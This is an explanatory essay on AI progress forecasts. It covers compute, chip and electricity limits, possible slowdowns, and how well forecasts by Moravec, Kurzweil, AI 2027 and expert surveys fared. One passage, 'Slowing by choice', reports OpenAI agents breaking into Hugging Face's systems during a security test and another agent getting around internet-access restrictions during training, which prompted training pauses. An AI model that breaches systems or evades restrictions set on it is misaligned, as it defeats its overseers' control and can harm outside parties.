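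Individual companies are growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic alone would be spending 10 trillion dollars a year by late 2030.

Investors could lose confidence well before that. Econbrowser's *Imagine* (July 2026) compared American business investment with the dot-com boom. If AI share prices had already peaked and investment followed three quarters later, investment would peak in the first quarter of 2027. Professional forecasters, however, expected it to keep growing. The comparison is also imperfect because most large technology companies had been able to pay for their investment from retained earnings and were only beginning to borrow.

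### Chips and electricity

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Longer runs account for part of the difference. The rest must come from using a growing share of the world's AI chips for a single run, which can't continue indefinitely.

The number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows slowly, which limits chip production. AI companies have been getting more chips partly by taking production capacity from phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects AI to absorb a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, leaving much less to take. Supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

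Extrapolating electricity use gives a similar date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At the same 2.5-fold rate, OpenAI would reach about 470 gigawatts by the end of 2031, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

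The next table removes these sources of growth one at a time. Its last column uses Ho and colleagues' estimates of how the time horizon responds to compute. It also assumes that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year. The final row assumes that the chips from each machine improve as quickly as price-performance has.

| Situation | Growth in training compute per year | Doubling time of compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
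|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 5 times | 5 months | 3.9 months |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 7 months | 4.4 months |
| The largest runs also stop taking a bigger share of AI chips | 2.5 times | 9 months | 5.0 months |
| AI also stops taking a bigger share of chip production | 1.7 times | 16 months | 5.8 months |

Compute eventually doubles only about a third as often, but the time horizon keeps doubling about twice a year, provided algorithms continue to improve at the same rate. If researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms, those improvements will slow too. In the worst case considered here, they would slow in proportion to compute, and the horizon would double only about once a year.

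Going from a week of work to a year of work takes between five and six doublings. Those doublings would take just under two years at the current pace, almost three years at the rate in the last row, and nearly six years if algorithmic progress slowed as much as compute.

### Slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, who considers the returns to compute very poor, expects an earlier slowdown. In the 2026 discussion of his work on scaling, he forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

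The cost of running AI was another reason to expect a slowdown soon. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from letting models use more compute on each question. If that continued, AI would eventually cost more than the people it was meant to replace. He has since largely withdrawn the argument, because Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that completing METR's tasks with AI still cost only around 3 per cent as much as human labour. Models were using far more compute mainly because they were doing longer tasks, which also take people longer. The finding comes from one analysis of one benchmark, but it removes much of the reason to expect running costs to stop progress in the next few years.

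The best reply to Ord is that the growth in compute for 2027 is already largely planned, while its hardest limits probably come around 2029 or 2030. OpenAI's forecast implies that growth in data-centre capacity will slow only from threefold to 2.5-fold a year. Developers are also getting more from each chip. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. AI that speeds up AI research could also offset some of the later slowdown, though this effect still looks weak.

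Ord could still be right, because even if compute is plentiful, each increase may add less capability than before. But a forecast of slowing in 2027 depends mainly on poorer returns to compute or a loss of investor confidence. Physical shortages are a better argument for slowing at the end of the decade.

### Slowing by choice

Companies can also decide to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them with tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic suspended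 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions followed growing support for being able to slow AI down. Wiblin reports that by early July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had all said they wanted the ability to carry out a coordinated pause. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of progress.

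A two-week pause at one company barely affects a forecast measured in years. If every leading developer stopped for a year, the time horizon would fall three doublings behind its current trend, and forecasters could not have predicted this from METR's past data or a count of available chips.

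## How the forecasts have fared

Comparing forecasts with what happened requires a rule for what counts as a hit. One option is to compare how long a forecaster expected something to take with how long it took:

pace = predicted wait / actual wait

A pace of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, 2 means progress was twice as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. A forecast counts as a hit here if its pace is between 0.75 and 1.33, so an event forecast to be ten years away has to happen in 7.5 to 13.3 years. These limits are arbitrary, but they allow the same factor of error in both directions.

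### Hardware and abilities

Hans Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was about right. He expected a computer costing about $1,000 to match his estimate of the brain's power, 10^14 operations a second, in the 2020s. According to Carlsmith, a chip with that speed cost about $10,000 in 2020. If price-performance has since doubled every 1.9 years, the price reached $1,000 in 2026. Measured against 2025, the middle of Moravec's range, progress ran at about 0.95 times the pace he forecast. Although this compares a chip with a complete computer, the result is impressive for a 27-year forecast.

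Kurzweil extrapolated the same trend, but his prediction was too high. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro and puts the shortfall at a factor of about 1,000. That overstates the shortfall, because specialised chips gave more computing per dollar. At Carlsmith's price, $6,000 would have bought about 6 × 10^13 operations a second, about 1/330 of what Kurzweil predicted. Closing that gap at one doubling every 1.9 years would take until about 2035, which makes the pace 0.56 (the 20 years he predicted divided by the roughly 36 needed).

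Kurzweil was right to expect exponential growth, but his doubling time was too short. A forecast based on doubling every year will be about 300 times too high after twenty years if each doubling actually takes 1.7 years.

Both men were less accurate about what machines would be able to do. In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec expected general-purpose robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. Ordinary computers had the processing power he assigned to a lizard well before 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot. Rodney Brooks's complaints about robot hands suggest that robots had still not fully reached this first stage in 2026.

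Kurzweil's other predictions for 2009 and 2019 covered products and daily life as well as AI. By his own count, 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 were correct, or 127 of 147 on a longer list. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which compares several independent assessments, concludes that he can't claim an accuracy above 50 per cent. The harshest assessors judged 30 per cent of the predictions true and 57 per cent false. Even 30 per cent is well above chance, since predictions this specific are far less likely than a coin toss to be right by luck.

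The predictions for 2019 did worse. Volunteers judged 24 per cent true or weakly true and 67 per cent false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make the other person seem present. Assuming too short a doubling time would produce this decline, because the resulting error grows with the length of the forecast. But different people assessed the two sets of predictions, and some of the predicted products may have failed because few people wanted them.

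Some of Kurzweil's missed predictions may still come true, but by his own standard their lateness matters. He began studying technological trends because he thought companies often failed by building the right thing at the wrong time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) offers an explanation for why hardware has been easier to forecast than AI abilities. It distinguishes "grind", which takes a lot of steady work and money, from insight, which takes a new idea. People predict grind fairly well because the efforts of many engineers average out, and Moore's law is the extreme example. Nobody knows how to predict an insight. A forecaster who infers the date of human-level AI from the date of sufficient hardware therefore has to show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found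 that many skipped this step.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent within the year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Growth in the scenario is faster than exponential because AI increasingly improves itself.

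In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which is a miss under the rule above.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
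| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in METR's 80% time horizon | Pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the forecasters had published an incorrect graph of their model's predictions. Growth in the time horizon kept pace with what the model implied but was a third slower than the graph showed.

The overall grade also depends on how the measures are combined. The fifteen individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The forecasters preferred to average by category, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which had grown mostly as expected. They thought compute was a weaker indicator than capabilities of how close AI was.

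In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the rise may be because the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 75 per cent, just inside the limit for a hit. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, whereas the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. But China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and AI companies were less secure than the scenario assumed.

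The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario reached that level five months later, so progress on this measure is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. Even the most aggressive forecast from their model, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

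Kokotajlo and his colleagues now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave such AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

This is a large change to base mainly on one redacted report. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and still would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". In August, AI's contribution to software research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. Either it grew extremely quickly in three months, or at least one of the estimates was wrong.

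Naam thinks *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He argues that evaluators choose tasks a computer can score, which makes AI look better than it is at messier work. Grading the forecast mainly on benchmarks and revenue could therefore be too generous.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is some reason to take him seriously. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a five-year forecast that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as almost entirely right. Scott Alexander, who wrote that review, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly neutral, but he lists misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen.

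### Forecasts that were too slow

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in 2016. Dividing the 100 years forecast by the 19 it took gives a pace of 5.3, a far bigger miss than Kurzweil's on hardware.

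The LEAP panel provides better evidence than one remark in a newspaper. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to collect dated predictions from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions). Benjamin Todd, a panel member, compared several of its forecasts with results up to October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
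|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on the two tests than most of the panel did, so the typical forecast was even further off. He found that experts did better than superforecasters and the public, but they too expected slower progress than occurred. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

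Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, tended to predict developments too early. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. He also thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them. If the proof is correct, the milestone arrived about 17 times as fast as the median forecast. Checking the proof could take years.

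Forecasts for 2025 often predicted faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists an AI researcher's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Neither happened. In a survey at the start of the year, forecasters expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by December, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

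Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also finds that forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks, but not by enough to justify changing their views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains. Others expect similar gains but still think human-level AI is far away because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it, a disagreement that benchmark results can't settle.

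On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. This milestone is narrow and requires a single system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date depends partly on whether anyone runs them. For a broader form of general AI, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports a Metaculus median of 2033 as of February 2026. By late July, the median for the site's more demanding question was October 2032.

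### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has been asking researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates by which the researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of this happening.

| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
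| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The exact years depend on the analysis. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, AI Impacts' next report gave the 2022 figure as 2060. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

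Researchers' forecast wait for human-level AI fell by 27 years in eight years, whereas it would have fallen by only eight if they had kept the same date. Nobody can score these forecasts until human-level AI arrives, so the change shows only that later respondents, who were partly different people, thought the earlier dates were too late. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied to the latest survey, and researchers at leading AI companies were probably under-represented. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so even the newest forecast predates nearly two years of progress.

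The forecasts still depend more on the definition used than on the survey year. In the 2024 survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. The median for occupations had also moved closer, from 2116 in the 2023 survey.

### Ninety-five older predictions

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI, made from the 1950s onwards. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. The predictions often differed from one another by fifty years.

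About a third of the predictions had AI arriving 16 to 25 years after they were made. One suggested reason is that a date this far off makes a researcher's work seem important without risking an embarrassing failure before retirement. The predictions did not fit a second theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test this theory were within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

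The most quoted result of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. The analysis had treated a column describing how people reached their predictions as a list of experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction.

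Armstrong then compared actual groups and found clear differences, although the data were sparse.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who choose to work on general AI probably thought it was achievable soon before they entered the field, so their optimism may not come from what they learned there.

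Armstrong and Sotala also noted that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. But human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the failed predictions were those with earlier dates. Until a milestone is reached, only forecasts that put it too early can be shown to be wrong, so a forecast of 300 years can't have failed yet. Go is different because a computer has won, which revealed the forecasts that had put the win too late.

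The choice of predictions creates another bias. People remember Hut's prediction of a hundred years because it was so wrong, and public promises of early success attract attention for the same reason. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh deliberately chose five well-known cases for *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). These cases are useful for studying arguments but not for estimating how often predictions fail. Most of the published predictions from before 1980 were too early. Yet when the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed a larger group of his colleagues in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to record that whole survey as one prediction.

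More recent records contain more predictions, but few independent tests. If AI improves unexpectedly quickly one year, scores on several benchmarks will rise together, and revenue may follow. Fifteen predictions about 2025 are therefore much weaker evidence than fifteen predictions about different decades. Armstrong and Sotala thought experts failed to improve because most never find out whether their forecasts were right. The new panels help by asking about milestones only a year or two away.

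### Speed or shape

Hardware gives the clearest evidence about the shape of the curve. If price-performance doubled every 1.9 years from 1998 to 2026, it rose about 27,000-fold. Extending the initial yearly gain in a straight line would have given only a 13-fold rise. Kurzweil's forecast was off by a large factor, 330, but an exponential with a slightly longer doubling time would match the actual rise, while no plausible straight line would.

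Evidence about AI itself is more mixed. Progress in language contradicted the steady rates in Hanson's survey, but progress in robotic grasping did not. Nvidia's revenue followed Erdil's exponential curve more closely than his other two, and METR's later time horizons exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. These comparisons can be evidence for or against a curve's shape because each curve predicted a different value for the same quantity.

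Hut's forecast can't help distinguish linear from exponential extrapolation, because he didn't project a measured rate of improvement. His forecast would have been wrong whether progress reached the goal in 19 years linearly or exponentially. The changing survey medians have the same limitation, as does the 65 per cent grade for *AI 2027*, which compares the speed of progress in 2025 with a scenario whose sharpest acceleration was still two years away.

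Todd misjudged both the speed of progress and the shape of its curve. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also projected percentage points in a straight line, not appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. This made his forecasts too low even where he had the recent trend right.

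METR's November estimate is the first direct evidence on the acceleration that *AI 2027* depends on, but a single faster period could also be the start of a new constant rate. The choice of curve may not matter much over the next year or so. Lifland and colleagues linearly extrapolated "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and got a date in 2027 for AI that can replace human researchers. They got a later date, mid-2028, when they exponentially extrapolated employees' reports of how much more productive AI makes them.
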